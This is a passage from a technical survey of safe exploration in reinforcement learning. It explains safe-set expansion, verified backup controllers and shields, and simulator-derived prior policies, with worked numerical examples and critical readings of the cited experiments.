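The region of attraction can then extend to 0.9 if the check also passes at every position closer in. A computer cannot check infinitely many positions, so it checks a grid. The check covers the states between grid points by requiring $v$ to fall by an extra amount, which depends on the grid spacing and on the Lipschitz constants of $v$, the dynamics and the policy.

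Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest using the prior model to design the first policy, which has to work only near the goal, because most such models are accurate there and get worse further away. The agent then looks for the state and action it is most uncertain about, among those sure to keep it inside the current safe region. It takes the measurement, updates the model and computes a new policy with a larger safe region. Whenever exploration brings the agent to the edge of this region, it falls back on its current policy, so the backup policy covers more states as the region grows.

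Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the estimated region always lies inside the true one and no measurement takes the system out of it. After a finite number of measurements, the agent has also explored at least as much as an oracle that starts from the same seed and knows the relevant effects of the dynamics to within $\epsilon$ inside its safe set. This exploration guarantee assumes that the RKHS norm of the model error has a known bound and that the agent can steer to any state in the region.

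They tested a practical version on a simulated inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor must balance upright. The motor was too weak to save the rod once it tilted beyond a certain angle. The prior model had too low a mass and no friction, so the first policy pushed too weakly and worked only for small tilts. After 50 data points, a neural network policy had a larger estimated region of attraction, which lay inside the true one, and controlled the rod far better than the first policy. The pendulum never fell during learning.

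The experiment had weaker guarantees than the theory. Berkenkamp and colleagues found the theoretical error bands too wide to be useful, so they set $\beta$ to 2, which gives a guarantee for each state individually rather than for all states at once. Their practical version also lacks the proof of full exploration. The pendulum has only two state variables, an angle and a speed. A grid with 100 points per variable would require 10,000 checks for two variables and a trillion for six.

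### Expanding a set of policies

One way around the grid is to put whole policies in the safe set instead of states. As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ACTSAFE*, call a policy safe if its expected total cost over an episode is at most a limit $d$, where the cost might be 1 for each collision. This is a weaker notion of safety than before, since a limit above zero permits an occasional collision. The seed is a non-empty set of policies that meet the limit. A new policy $\pi$ joins the set if some policy $\pi'$ already in it satisfies

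$P(\pi') + D(\pi, \pi') \le d$

Here $P(\pi')$ is the highest expected cost of $\pi'$ under any model in the model set, and $D(\pi,\pi')$ is an upper bound on how much the expected cost could rise if the agent switched from $\pi'$ to $\pi$. The rule is the same as for the row of cells, with costs in place of margins and policies in place of cells.

The distance $D$ is very cautious. Leaving out the caps on its terms, each step of an episode adds

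$L_c\,\Delta + T\,C_{\max}\,\dfrac{L_f\,\Delta}{\sigma}$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two policies' actions, $L_c$ and $L_f$ are the Lipschitz constants of the cost and the dynamics, $T$ is the number of steps, $C_{\max}$ is the highest cost per step and $\sigma$ is the size of the random noise. The second term is there because a different action may lead to a different state, after which the rest of the episode could go as badly as possible.

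Suppose an episode has 100 steps, the cost per step is at most 1, $L_f$ is 1 and $\sigma$ is 0.1. If the actions of two policies differ by only 0.001, the second term is 1 per step, or 100 over the episode, which is the highest possible total cost. The rule therefore cannot certify one policy from the other under any meaningful limit. To bring $D$ down to about 1, the actions would have to differ by no more than 0.00001.

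As and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is hard to implement when states and actions are continuous, and they use it mainly for their proofs. Their practical version accepts any policy whose expected cost stays within the limit under the worst of the learned models, whether or not it resembles a policy already in the set. With a Gaussian process, the kernel still encodes an assumption of smoothness and determines how quickly the error bands widen away from the data.

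The agent first ignores the reward and runs the safe policies that should take it to the states it knows least about. Once the safe set is large enough, it looks for the best policy in the set. As and colleagues prove that the idealised version stays within the cost limit in every episode with probability at least $1-\delta$, and that after finitely many episodes it is within $\epsilon$ of the best policy that a given number of expansions could reach.

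In tests on two simulated tasks, a pendulum and a pole balanced on a cart, the practical version with Gaussian processes never violated the constraints during ten episodes of exploration. A variant that planned with the average model instead of the worst one did violate them. The safe agent's caution left it with a lower reward.

Their tests with camera images provide less evidence about safe seeds, because their agent did not start with one. As and colleagues consider it impractical to keep a freshly initialised neural network safe without prior knowledge, so each agent first collected data for 200,000 steps, less than 5% of the total, with no penalty for unsafe behaviour. Afterwards, their agent violated the constraints much less than the methods they compared it with.

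### Learning without resets

ActSafe works in episodes, so someone has to reset the system after each one. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* doesn't need resets. Its goal is "maximum safe dynamics learning", which means that the agent learns the dynamics well enough to certify every safe policy it could reach, up to a tolerance.

The agent starts in a known safe set and plans a fixed number of steps ahead. Under every model in the model set, the plan must respect the constraints and end back in the safe set. Under at least one model, it must also pass through a state where the uncertainty is large. If the agent reaches that state, it takes a measurement there. It may end up somewhere else because it does not know the true dynamics, but then that model must have been inaccurate somewhere along the route, where the agent has just taken measurements.

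To make this precise, suppose that the model is accurate to within $\epsilon_c$ at every point on the route, that the noise is at most $\eta$, and that the dynamics magnify an existing error by at most a factor $L$ per step. After $h$ steps, the planned and actual positions can differ by at most

$(\epsilon_c + \eta)(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{h-1})$

A larger difference proves that the model's error exceeded $\epsilon_c$ at some point. If $L$ is 1.1, the sum in the second bracket is about 16 for a 10-step plan and about 1,160 for a 50-step plan, so the method suits short plans much better than long ones.

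With probability at least $1-\delta$, the agent never violates a constraint and finishes exploring after a finite number of plans. A second version of the algorithm learns only as much as its task requires. It stops exploring when the reward it can already guarantee is close to the best reward possible under any remaining model. In simulations of a racing car with four state variables and a drone with six, this version had about a tenth of the cumulative regret of two alternatives, one that did not learn and one that explored before pursuing reward. Computing a control sequence for the car took about 32 milliseconds, fast enough for real-time use.

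This approach requires more prior knowledge, though. The designer must supply a safe set and a policy that keeps the system inside it under every model in the initial model set. The agent must be able to move between any two states of the safe set within a fixed time, and the designer must know bounds on the noise and on the RKHS norm of the dynamics. For the second version, the designer must already know the dynamics inside the safe set to within $\epsilon_c$. A rover parked on flat ground may well meet all these conditions, but a drone in flight needs a working hover controller first.

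### Cheaper estimates and random movement

Two papers from 2026 return to certifying states. Murali and colleagues reduce both the computation and the assumptions. Updating a Gaussian process takes time cubic in the number of measurements, so they instead use a weighted average of the measurements within a distance $\lambda$ of each state. On a finite map, a new measurement changes only a few running totals, so the update time doesn't depend on the number of earlier measurements.

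They do not need a bound on an RKHS norm. The designer supplies the seed, the Lipschitz constant $L$, a bound on the size of the noise and, as in SafeMDP, complete knowledge of where each action leads. This simplicity limits precision, because the average includes readings from neighbouring states whose true values may differ by up to $L\lambda$. The error band therefore never gets narrower than $L\lambda$ on either side, however many measurements are taken.

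In one experiment, a simulated rover explored a 40-by-40-cell map made from satellite data of Mars, where slopes steeper than 29° counted as unsafe. The safety value was minus the tangent of the slope, $L$ was 0.08 per cell and $\lambda$ was one cell. On a 10° slope, the margin is 0.554 − 0.176, or about 0.38. Subtracting the permanent error of 0.08 leaves 0.30, so even with perfect readings the rover can certify cells at most three cells away.

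The new method finished exploring in 0.79 seconds without violating the constraint. SNO-MDP, an earlier method based on Gaussian processes, took 10.73 seconds and violated it once. Murali and colleagues report that their method certified 1,979 safe states, against 674 for SNO-MDP. But a 40-by-40 map has only 1,600 cells, about a sixth of them unsafe, so 1,979 cannot be a count of different safe cells, and the comparison deserves little weight until someone explains the figure. The difference in speed does not depend on that count. Murali and colleagues acknowledge that their method expands more cautiously and needs more measurements.

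Both SafeMDP and this method assume that an action always has the same result. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to actions whose results vary, as when a rover on sand may slide sideways. The agent knows the probability of each result of an action, but not how safe the states are. The agent needs a Lipschitz constant for safety and a starting set in which it can always find an action guaranteed to keep it safe.

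In one test by Shinde and colleagues, a robot that tries to move up one cell succeeds with probability 0.35 and otherwise slides to one of the two diagonal cells with equal chance. The agent allows the move only if it has certified all three cells and can return to the safe set from each. The robot can also slide on the way back, so it can't rely on a fixed route. Shinde and colleagues therefore require that wherever it slides, it still has some chance of getting back and no chance of leaving the certified cells. On a finite map, it then eventually returns with probability 1.

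| Test by Shinde and colleagues | Method | Reached the goal | Violated safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid map, 80 trials | Earlier method | 35% | 65% |
| | Safe Stochastic Explorer | 100% | 0% |
| Continuous map, 425 trials | Earlier method | 41.8% | 49.8% |
| | Safe Stochastic Explorer | 70.4% | 6.8% |
| | The same, with shrinking error bands | 88.5% | 9.9% |

The earlier method in the table ignores randomness when it plans, although Shinde and colleagues let it check the next intended state before each move. On the continuous map, their own agent neither reached the goal nor violated safety in about 23% of trials. The continuous version doesn't require that the agent be able to return, because keeping track of the states it can return from is too difficult there. As a result, the agent can get stuck. In the last row, the agent narrows its error bands by 1% whenever it runs out of places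 to explore, and it reaches the goal more often but also violates safety more often.

Shinde and colleagues attribute most of the remaining violations to poorly chosen parameters of the Gaussian process. The grid results show that the expansion rule can work despite a lot of randomness if the agent knows the probabilities. The continuous results suggest that a wrong smoothness assumption may be more dangerous than randomness.

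They also tested the method on a real robot arm that had to push its way between crisp cans without tipping any of them too far. The cans looked alike but contained different amounts of stones and packing foam. The arm reached the other side safely in both arrangements they tried, while a controller that headed straight for the goal knocked cans over. The evidence is encouraging but slight, because a controller that ignores the cans is easy to beat.

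### Safe regions that the seed cannot reach

All these methods can explore only what they can reach from the seed through an unbroken chain of safe steps. Suppose the row continues beyond the unsafe cell 4 with cells 5, 6 and 7, which have margins of 0.7, 1.6 and 2.5, and the rover's target is in cell 7. A rover that starts in cell 0 will explore cells 0 to 3 and stop, while one that starts in cell 7 will explore cells 5 to 7 and stop. Both explore perfectly by SafeMDP's standard, even though the first never finds the target.

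The same happens with policies and settings. A turbine may run smoothly below and above the speed at which its shaft resonates, but shake itself apart at that speed. If a method starts at a low speed, the margin shrinks as it approaches the resonance, and it never certifies the higher range. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* therefore guarantees finding only those safe policies that are connected, through a continuous path of safe policies, to one the agent can already certify. It guarantees near-optimal reward only among these policies, so the best policy overall may be far better than the one the agent settles on.

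Those who hold this view reply that no safe method could do better. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* argues that the agent would have to run policies that might be unsafe to discover a disconnected policy. The rover in cell 3 has no evidence of safe ground beyond cell 4, and it would have to cross cell 4 to get any. Sridharan and Yoo's non-expandable sets lead to the same conclusion, since an agent that guarantees safety cannot leave such a set.

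The reply is correct only for an agent that knows nothing beyond its seed, its measurements and a limit on how fast safety can change. Engineers run turbines above the resonant speed by accelerating quickly through the dangerous range, because they know that the vibration takes time to build up. Unlike a Lipschitz constant, a model of the shaft can express that kind of knowledge.

A second seed can also help if the designer knows of a safe place on the other side. When each trial starts afresh, as in controller tuning, the method can grow both sets, but a rover would still need someone to carry it from one to the other.

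## Keeping a verified backup controller within reach

A rover that grows its safe set cell by cell has to know that a cell is safe before it drives in, but a driver on an unfamiliar road can be safe without knowing what is around the next bend, as long as the car can stop within the stretch of road in view. Some researchers apply the same principle to learning systems. They verify one simple controller that can bring the system to safety, and let the agent take any action that leaves this controller able to do so.

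The idea comes from aviation and industrial control. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), Lui Sha described the Simplex architecture, in which a complicated, high-performance controller normally runs the system and a simple, thoroughly tested one is kept as a backup. A monitor switches to the simple controller before the system leaves the region from which it can still recover. Sha's example was the Boeing 777, whose secondary flight controller used the control laws of the older 747. Hans and colleagues brought the idea into reinforcement learning in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2008). They combined a function that rates how safe a state is with a backup policy that leads the system out of critical states, and tested both on a simplified gas turbine simulation.

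### Why verify the backup and not the learner

A learned policy is usually a neural network whose parameters change with every update, so the designer would have to prove it safe again after each one. Bastani (2019) points out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* that if the proof failed, the designer would still not know how to repair the network. A backup controller can stay the same throughout training, so one proof covers every version of the agent, including an untrained one that acts at random.

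The shield also has less to check than a proof in advance, which has to cover every arrangement of obstacles the robot might meet. The shield only has to simulate one manoeuvre from the current state, among the obstacles the sensors currently detect. Bastani notes that the computing time grows only in proportion to the length of the manoeuvre. If the computer runs out of time, the shield can treat the check as failed and use the backup.

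Bastani divides the backup controller into a recovery policy, which brings the robot to rest, and an equilibrium policy, which keeps it there. The recovery policy slows a running robot to a standstill, for example, and the equilibrium policy keeps it upright. The designer has to prove only that the equilibrium policy works near the resting point. The recovery policy can be a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, because the shield checks it in simulation before using it. If the recovery policy is poor, fewer states pass this check, which makes the shield more conservative but no less safe.

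### The recoverability check

When the dynamics are unknown, the shield simulates the agent's action and the backup manoeuvre inside the learned model. Because the model is uncertain, the shield predicts a set of possible states for each step, starting from a set around the measured state that allows for sensor error. It allows the action only if every set, up to a horizon of $N$ steps, lies entirely inside the safe region and the last lies entirely inside the invariant set.

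Suppose a car is 70 metres from a wall and travelling at 20 m/s. The backup policy is to brake hard, and the learned model predicts a deceleration between 5 and 7 m/s². The agent proposes to hold the car's speed for one second.

| Time | Who acts during the preceding second | Possible speed (m/s) | Possible distance to wall (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | – | 20 | 70 |
| 1 s | Agent | 20 | 50 |
| 2 s | Backup | 13 to 15 | 32.5 to 33.5 |
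| 3 s | Backup | 6 to 10 | 20 to 24 |
| 4 s | Backup | 0 to 5 | 12.5 to 21.4 |
| 5 s | Backup | 0 | 10 to 21.4 |

The car certainly stops at least 10 metres short of the wall, so the shield allows the action. The shield needs a five-second horizon to verify this. With a four-second horizon, it could not verify that the car would stop, so it would brake immediately.

One second later the car is 50 metres away, still at 20 m/s, and the agent proposes to hold its speed again. This would bring the car to 30 metres, but in the worst case it needs 40 metres to stop, so the check fails and the backup policy brakes.

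The car does not have to stop before the agent can act again. If the true deceleration is 6 m/s², the car is at 33 metres and 14 m/s after one second of braking. Holding that speed for the next second would bring it to 19 metres, slightly less than the 19.6 it might need to stop. After another second of braking instead, it is at 22 metres and 8 m/s, and the agent may hold its speed. If the agent could use the first second of braking to narrow its estimate of the deceleration to between 5.5 and 6.5 m/s², the car would need at most 17.8 metres to stop from 14 m/s, and the agent could act again a second sooner.

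### Why safety carries over from one step to the next

Bastani proves by induction that the shield works for a system whose dynamics are known exactly. The system starts inside the invariant set, so it starts in a recoverable state. Bastani then shows, in two cases, that if the system is in a recoverable state now, it will also be in one at the next step.

- If the agent's action passes the check, the shield has just established that the backup policy can rescue the system from the state that follows.
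- If the action fails the check, the backup policy acts. The system was recoverable, which means that a complete rescue was available. Carrying out the first step of a rescue leaves the system in a state from which the remaining steps still work.

Once the backup policy has returned the system to the invariant set, it keeps the system there. Every recoverable state is safe, so the system is always safe. This argument holds regardless of how the agent chooses its actions.

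With a learned model, the second case relies on an earlier check. When the shield prevented the car from holding its speed at 50 metres, it did not need a new proof that braking would work, because the check one second earlier had already covered braking from there. If the backup policy has been acting for several steps, the proof comes from the last check that passed. These proofs are valid only if the true state was inside the predicted sets, so the model must be calibrated at each check.

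### Adding up the risk

To allow for random disturbances, Goodall gives each check a tolerance $\epsilon_t$, the largest probability with which the backup policy may fail after the shield has approved an action. Theorem 3.1 adds these up. If the system starts in the invariant set, the probability of any violation in $T$ steps is at most

$\epsilon = \epsilon_0 + \epsilon_1 + \dots + \epsilon_T$

The sum is a valid upper bound even if the failures are dependent, because the probability of at least one of several events is never more than the sum of their probabilities. At a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ per step, the probability of staying safe is at least 1 − 200 × 10⁻⁴ = 0.98 over 200 steps, and at least 0.90 over 1,000.

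A robot that makes ten decisions a second takes 1,000 steps in less than two minutes. In an hour it takes 36,000 steps, for which the tolerances add up to 3.6, and a probability bound greater than 1 guarantees nothing. For long runs, Goodall shrinks the tolerance over time, for instance as $\epsilon_t = \epsilon/((t+1)^2\pi^2)$, so that the sum always stays below $\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is 0.1, the thousandth check is allowed a failure probability of only about 10⁻⁸. For a Gaussian distribution, this means leaving a margin of 5.6 standard deviations instead of the 3.7 needed for 10⁻⁴. The increase in caution is modest, but the shield then relies on the model being right about events that happen once in a hundred million steps.

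The calculation also omits the risk that accumulates over the steps of a rescue. Goodall's proof requires each predicted set to contain the state with probability $1-\epsilon_t$, but a rescue succeeds only if the state stays inside the safe region at every step. If a rescue takes 20 steps and each set fails to contain the state with probability 10⁻⁴, adding up the risks as before gives 0.002 per check, or 0.4 over 200 checks. The real risk is probably far lower, since most of the sets lie well away from the edge of the safe region and errors at successive steps tend to occur together. Still, justifying a figure of 0.98 requires a tighter argument than Goodall's.

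### Shielding with known dynamics

Bastani's version, model predictive shielding, assumes that the dynamics are deterministic and that the designer knows them exactly. This is realistic for some robots. For example, engineers have good models of how a car moves, even though the positions of walls and trees are unknown until the car's sensors detect them.

Bastani tested the method on a cart-pole, a cart that must keep a hinged pole upright by moving left and right. The cart had to travel to the right without letting the pole tilt by more than 0.15 radians, or about 9°. In 200-step runs, the learned policy was safe without any shield, so adding the shield only lowered its reward. A shield without a recovery policy did even worse, because the cart could never leave the invariant set and hardly moved.

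The shield proved its worth when Bastani let the same policies run for 1,000 steps instead of 200. The unshielded policy had learned to move quickly in short runs, and its safety probability fell to almost zero. The shielded version remained safe in every run, although neither the agent nor the recovery policy had trained on runs of that length. (The proof does not strictly cover this experiment, because Bastani used a polynomial approximation of the cart-pole's equations to find the invariant set.)

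When the model is exact, a longer horizon can only help, because it gives the backup policy more time to return the system to safety. But when the model is learned, each additional step also adds uncertainty to the prediction.

### Planning a way back with a partly learned model

In *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues study a system without random disturbances. Its dynamics are the sum of a known prior model and an unknown error. The designer supplies a backup controller and a safe region in which that controller never violates the constraints.

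Their method uses model predictive control, which plans several steps ahead, carries out the first action and then plans again. Every plan must keep all its uncertainty sets inside the constraints and finish inside the safe region. The computer therefore looks for a new escape route at each step instead of relying on a fixed manoeuvre such as braking. If it cannot find one, the system continues with the previous plan and switches to the backup controller when that plan ends. The induction is the same as before, with the unfinished plan in place of the backup manoeuvre.

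The uncertainty sets can grow quickly. For a system with one state variable and a linear prior model, and with the actions fixed in advance, the half-width $r_t$ of the set after $t$ steps follows the rule

$r_{t+1} = (|a| + L_g)\,r_t + \beta\sigma$

where $a$ is the factor by which the prior model multiplies the state, $L_g$ is the Lipschitz constant of the unknown error and $\beta\sigma$ is the error band of the learned model. If $a$ is 1, $L_g$ is 0.2 and $\beta\sigma$ is 0.05, the half-width is 0.05 after one step, 0.18 after three and 0.37 after five. Koller and colleagues reduce this growth by planning with feedback, so that later actions correct earlier deviations. The formula also shows that a backup controller doesn't remove the need for a smoothness constant. Their alternative version replaces $L_g$ with constants of the prior and learned models, which a computer can calculate,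 but it still needs a valid $\beta$.

Tests on a simulated inverted pendulum compared different horizons, with the method choosing the most informative measurements from which it could still return to safety. With a one-step horizon, it could explore only states one step outside the safe region and soon learned little more. A four-step horizon worked best. With five steps, the predicted sets became so wide that the method could approve few distant measurements.

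The risk here does not grow with the length of the run, as Goodall's sum does. The dynamics contain no randomness, so a plan can fail only if the learned model is wrong by more than its error band, and a single $\delta$ bounds the probability of that over the whole run. Koller and colleagues set $\beta$ to 2 in their experiments, as Berkenkamp and colleagues had done, so the full guarantee does not apply to those tests.

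The backup controller can also supply the first data. Koller and colleagues used theirs to collect 25 measurements of the pendulum inside the safe region before exploration began. *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification* (Gronauer and colleagues, 2024) relies on such data more heavily. Gronauer and colleagues train several neural networks to predict the dynamics, plan so that the system stays safe despite the networks' errors, and require only stored data from a safe controller as prior knowledge. They report far fewer safety violations than with comparable learning methods, though some still occurred.

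As with Schiffer and Janson's controller, such data show little about actions the backup controller never takes. The agent has to try some of those actions itself, and with a calibrated model it can take only cautious steps at first.

### A shield that does not know the task

A shield can keep an agent safe but leave it with less reward than it could safely earn. Koller and colleagues give an example in which an agent on a line of whole numbers can move one place left, move one place right or stay where it is. Negative positions are unsafe. The agent starts at 0 and gets a reward of 2 at −1 and 1 at +1.

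An agent that ignores safety chooses to go left. Suppose the shield replaces this with the most similar safe action, which is to stay put. The same thing happens at every later step, so the agent stays at 0 and never collects the reward at +1, which is one safe step away.

Koller and colleagues avoid this by planning two paths at once. The performance path extends far ahead and is planned for reward, while the safety path leads back to the safe region. Both must begin with the same action, so the computer chooses the most rewarding action that still leaves a way back. The paths can have different lengths. A racing driver, for example, must look well beyond the next corner to choose a good line, but only a short distance ahead to plan an emergency stop.

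In the cart-pole task, the cart had to travel to a target near the end of its rail without letting the pole fall. The method found no reasonable strategy when it planned only a safety path, even after eight practice episodes. Planning only a performance path led to crashes in many runs, and in almost all runs when the path was five steps long.

### Learning the whole model behind a shield

Goodall, working with Francesco Belardinelli, combines Bastani's check with a model learned entirely from data, and allows for random disturbances and sensor noise. The designer no longer needs a prior model to run the check, but the theorems still assume a good deal:

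- a linear backup controller, and an invariant set in which it keeps the real system whatever the disturbances;
- a start inside that set;
- a known limit on the disturbances and a known level of sensor noise;
- Lipschitz-continuous dynamics and a calibrated Gaussian process model;
- predictions close enough to a Gaussian distribution that the shield can ignore any other shape.

Theorem 3.1 adds up the risks, assuming the shield can identify recoverable states. By Theorem 4.1, if the learned model's predicted sets pass the check, the state is recoverable to within the chosen tolerance with probability at least $1-\delta$. The 0.98 in the example above therefore applies only if the model is calibrated, and $\delta$ is an additional risk.

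The Gaussian assumption saves a great deal of computing. A shield could instead simulate many random paths and count the failures, but rare failures require many simulations. To be 99% confident that the risk is below 10⁻⁴, it would need about

$\dfrac{\ln 100}{10^{-4}} \approx 46{,}000$

simulated paths without a failure, for every action. Goodall calculates only the mean and spread of each predicted set, which has an exact formula when the backup controller is linear. On the cart-pole, with a 20-step horizon, choosing an action took about 1.7 seconds this way and about 36 seconds with 5,000 simulated paths. Even 1.7 seconds is much too slow to balance a real pole.

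Goodall drew 5,000 sample paths per task to test whether the predictions were Gaussian. Most steps passed in the cart-pole and mountain car tasks, but 13 of 21 failed in the first obstacle task, and 13 of 20 failed in the shared test for the other three obstacle tasks. Goodall regards the departures as mostly negligible. They are small, and a test with 5,000 samples can detect even slight asymmetry. But a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ depends on the far tail of the distribution, where slight asymmetry can matter most.

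The agent practises without the shield inside the learned model, where a crash harms nothing. Each simulation starts from a state the real system has visited and runs for up to 16 steps. If the simulated path becomes unsafe, the program ends it and gives no further reward, which encourages the agent to avoid such paths. Only the shielded policy acts on the real system.

### Results on ten tasks

Goodall compared the method with four others on ten simulated tasks, with five runs each. Two tasks used a cart-pole. In a third, a weak car had to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley without hitting a wall behind it. Four required steering around obstacles, two required reaching a target within a speed limit, and the last used Hopper, a one-legged robot that has to hop forwards without falling.

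Model predictive shielding (MPS) and its later extension, Dynamic MPS, had more knowledge and an easier task, since they received the exact dynamics and ran without disturbances or sensor noise. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) and PPO-Lagrangian had less knowledge, with neither a model nor a backup controller, and they only try to keep the expected number of violations low. Goodall acknowledges that none of these comparisons is on equal terms.

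The table gives the average return (the total reward in a run) for five of the tasks, with the safety probability in brackets.

| Task | Goodall | MPS | Dynamic MPS | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole moving at a target speed | 30.7 (100%) | 43.2 (100%) | 65.1 (100%) | 152.0 (98%) | 171.0 (81%) |
| Car in a valley | 91.3 (100%) | 85.1 (100%) | 81.2 (100%) | −30.4 (99.5%) | 73.2 (88%) |
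| Second obstacle task | 22.9 (100%) | −1.8 (100%) | 20.2 (100%) | 15.3 (94%) | 34.2 (0%) |
| Straight road with speed limit | 23.0 (100%) | 22.7 (100%) | 22.8 (100%) | 22.9 (97%) | 22.9 (0%) |
| Hopper | 1,000 (100%) | 1,000 (100%) | 1,000 (100%) | 1,005 (98%) | 624 (0%) |

Goodall's method had a safety probability of 100% on all ten tasks and the highest return among the fully safe methods on seven. Two of those seven were ties, and on the three harder obstacle tasks its lead over Dynamic MPS was smaller than the standard errors. These results suggest that a shield with a learned model did about as well as shields with a perfect one. On the moving cart-pole, however, all three shielded methods earned less than half as much as CPO, which was safe 98% of the time.

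The safety figures are from the end of training, so they exclude the early violations, which Goodall attributes to poor calibration. High uncertainty alone should not cause violations, because the wide uncertainty sets would fail the check and the backup controller would act. The violations suggest an overconfident model, perhaps one whose kernel settings were fitted to very few measurements. The algorithm also begins by filling its memory with random experience, and neither theorem covers this step. The designer could let the backup controller collect these data instead, as Koller and colleagues did. The experiments support the claim that the shield is safe once it has a good model, but they don't show that it can acquire one safely.

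The shield also has to stay on after training. The learned policies were still unsafe without it, because the agent optimises reward and relies on the shield for much of its safety.

Goodall's reports are inconsistent about the risk allowed per step. The caption to the results in the conference paper gives 10⁻⁵, but the theoretical bounds printed beside them are 0.98 for most 200-step tasks and 0.90 for the 1,000-step tasks, which match 10⁻⁴. At 10⁻⁵ they would be 0.998 and 0.99. The longer version lists a default safety level of 0.9999 per step, which also matches 10⁻⁴, as does the figure of 46,000 simulated paths. For the two road tasks, the printed bound of 0.99 would fit runs of 100 steps, but the appendix gives 200. The weaker bounds are the ones to rely on.

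### When the backup controller can rescue too little

On Hopper, the shield overrode the agent's actions at every step. The robot received one point per step for staying upright, plus a bonus for moving forwards. It scored exactly 1,000 after 1,000 steps, which is what it would get for standing still.

The learned model was probably not the cause, since MPS and Dynamic MPS got the same score with the exact dynamics. The invariant set was tiny compared with the range of movements in hopping, so the backup controller could recover from almost none of the states the agent tried to visit. Goodall concludes that the method's performance depends critically on the backup controller's quality and the size of this set, and suggests learning better backup controllers.

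Rabiee and Safari (2025), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, propose a method called RLBUS that starts with several backup policies. A state is recoverable if at least one of these policies can keep the system safe from there. For example, a car might avoid a crash by braking or swerving. RLBUS then uses reinforcement learning to train another backup policy that can recover from states the original ones cannot. Adding a policy never makes a recoverable state unrecoverable, because the old policies are still available. As the recoverable region grows, the agent can explore more widely. Rabiee and Safari report no safety violations during training on an inverted pendulum, and better performance than with the original region.

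The training is "model-free" only in how the new policy learns. The shield still needs a model of the dynamics, because its backup control barrier functions simulate a backup policy's path to measure how safely it would bring the system back. RLBUS therefore addresses the problem that stopped Hopper, a backup controller with too little reach, but not the problem of an unknown model. To use it with a learned model, a designer would have to test each new backup policy against the model's errors, which would be largest in the unfamiliar states that the policy is trained to rescue the system from.

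## Starting from a cautious policy made in simulation or from past data

Hopper's backup controller could keep the robot upright, but it did not help the robot learn to hop. A company that builds such a robot usually has something more useful, such as the simulator it used to design the robot or recordings from earlier machines. Both are imperfect, but an agent can use either to learn a policy that already does the task, slowly and with wide safety margins. On this view, that policy is the natural starting point for safe learning.

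Engineers don't have to invent anything new to use this approach, because they already train robots in simulators, where a crash damages nothing and hours of practice take minutes. A prior policy also gives the agent a rough way to do the task, which a braking rule cannot.

Wendl and colleagues tested the second advantage on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal half as wide as the one in its earlier training. The robot learned fastest when it started from the earlier policy and also fell back on that policy when in danger. With a hand-written braking rule as the fallback, it stayed within its safety limit but learned more slowly. Robots that started from scratch did not master the task in 200 episodes with either fallback, so a good starting policy mattered more in this test than a good fallback.

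### Turning a simulator or a dataset into a model set

A simulator predicts a next state $\mu_0(x,u)$ for each state $x$ and action $u$. The difference between this prediction and what really happens is called the sim-to-real gap. If the designer can name a limit $e(x,u)$ on the gap, the model set before any real data is

$\mathcal F_0 = \{ f : |f(x,u) - \mu_0(x,u)| \le e(x,u) \text{ for all } x, u \}$

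If a simulated car brakes at 7 m/s² and its engineers trust this figure to within 1.5 m/s², the set contains every car that brakes at between 5.5 and 8.5 m/s². The error limit might be small for gentle driving and large for skids, which simulators reproduce badly.

Past data lead to the same kind of safe set. The designer fits a model to the data and uses it to get both the prediction and the width of the uncertainty band. If the recorded drivers never went faster than 50 km/h, for example, the model's predictions for braking from 100 km/h will be very uncertain.

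In both cases, the guarantees hold only if the true dynamics lie inside the set. With a simulator, this depends on how well the engineers judge the gap between the simulator and the real system, while with past data it depends on the assumptions that let the model generalise from one measurement to another.

### Training a policy that is safe for the whole set

For the methods in this section, as for ActSafe, a policy is safe if its expected total cost over an episode is at most a budget $d$. Some of the methods also discount future costs, multiplying the cost at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is slightly below 1.

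Engineers often prepare robots for the real world by domain randomisation. They vary the simulator's physical parameters, such as friction or limb length, and train one policy on all the variants. To add safety, they usually require the average cost over the variants to stay within the budget. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) points out that this average can underestimate the real cost. Suppose the budget is 10 and a policy costs 4, 5, 6, 7 and 12 on five simulated cars. The average is 6.8, so the policy passes, but it will exceed the budget if the real car resembles the fifth.

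They prove that the real cost is at most the average simulated cost plus

$\dfrac{\gamma L_C}{1-\gamma} \times \text{average gap}$

where $L_C$ is the largest rate at which the expected future cost can change with the state. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, $L_C$ is 0.5 and the average gap is 0.05, the extra term is about 2.5. A policy with a simulated cost of up to 7.5 would then be safe for a budget of 10.

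Nobody knows $L_C$ or the gap in advance, and As and colleagues acknowledge that estimating them takes data from the real system. SPiDR therefore uses a substitute that needs only the simulator. At each step, it predicts the next state with several randomised variants of the simulator and adds a penalty to the cost in proportion to how much the predictions differ. The policy learns to avoid situations in which small changes in the physics have large effects. For a four-legged robot, the predictions differed most when the robot stumbled or flipped over.

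SPiDR proves that a policy trained with a large enough penalty is safe on the real system from the first run, provided some policy can meet the penalised budget. It also kept two real robots within their constraints without any training on the hardware.

Disagreement among the variants reflects only what the designer thought to vary. If none of the variants includes tyre slip, they may all agree and all be wrong. SPiDR's proof rules out this case by assuming that the mismatch is bounded and that the penalty is large enough to cover it.

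### SOOPER's four assumptions

A policy that is safe under every model in a wide set will often be slow, so the next step is to improve it on the real system. SOOPER, the method that Wendl and colleagues propose, does this while keeping the prior policy as a fallback. The proofs rest on four assumptions:

- The dynamics include random Gaussian noise of the same size at every step.
- The dynamics, reward, cost and model uncertainty are Lipschitz continuous, with known constants.
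- The dynamics have an RKHS norm below a known bound.
- The prior policy meets the budget under every model in $\mathcal F_0$. From every state, it also has an expected future cost no higher than that of the best safe policy.

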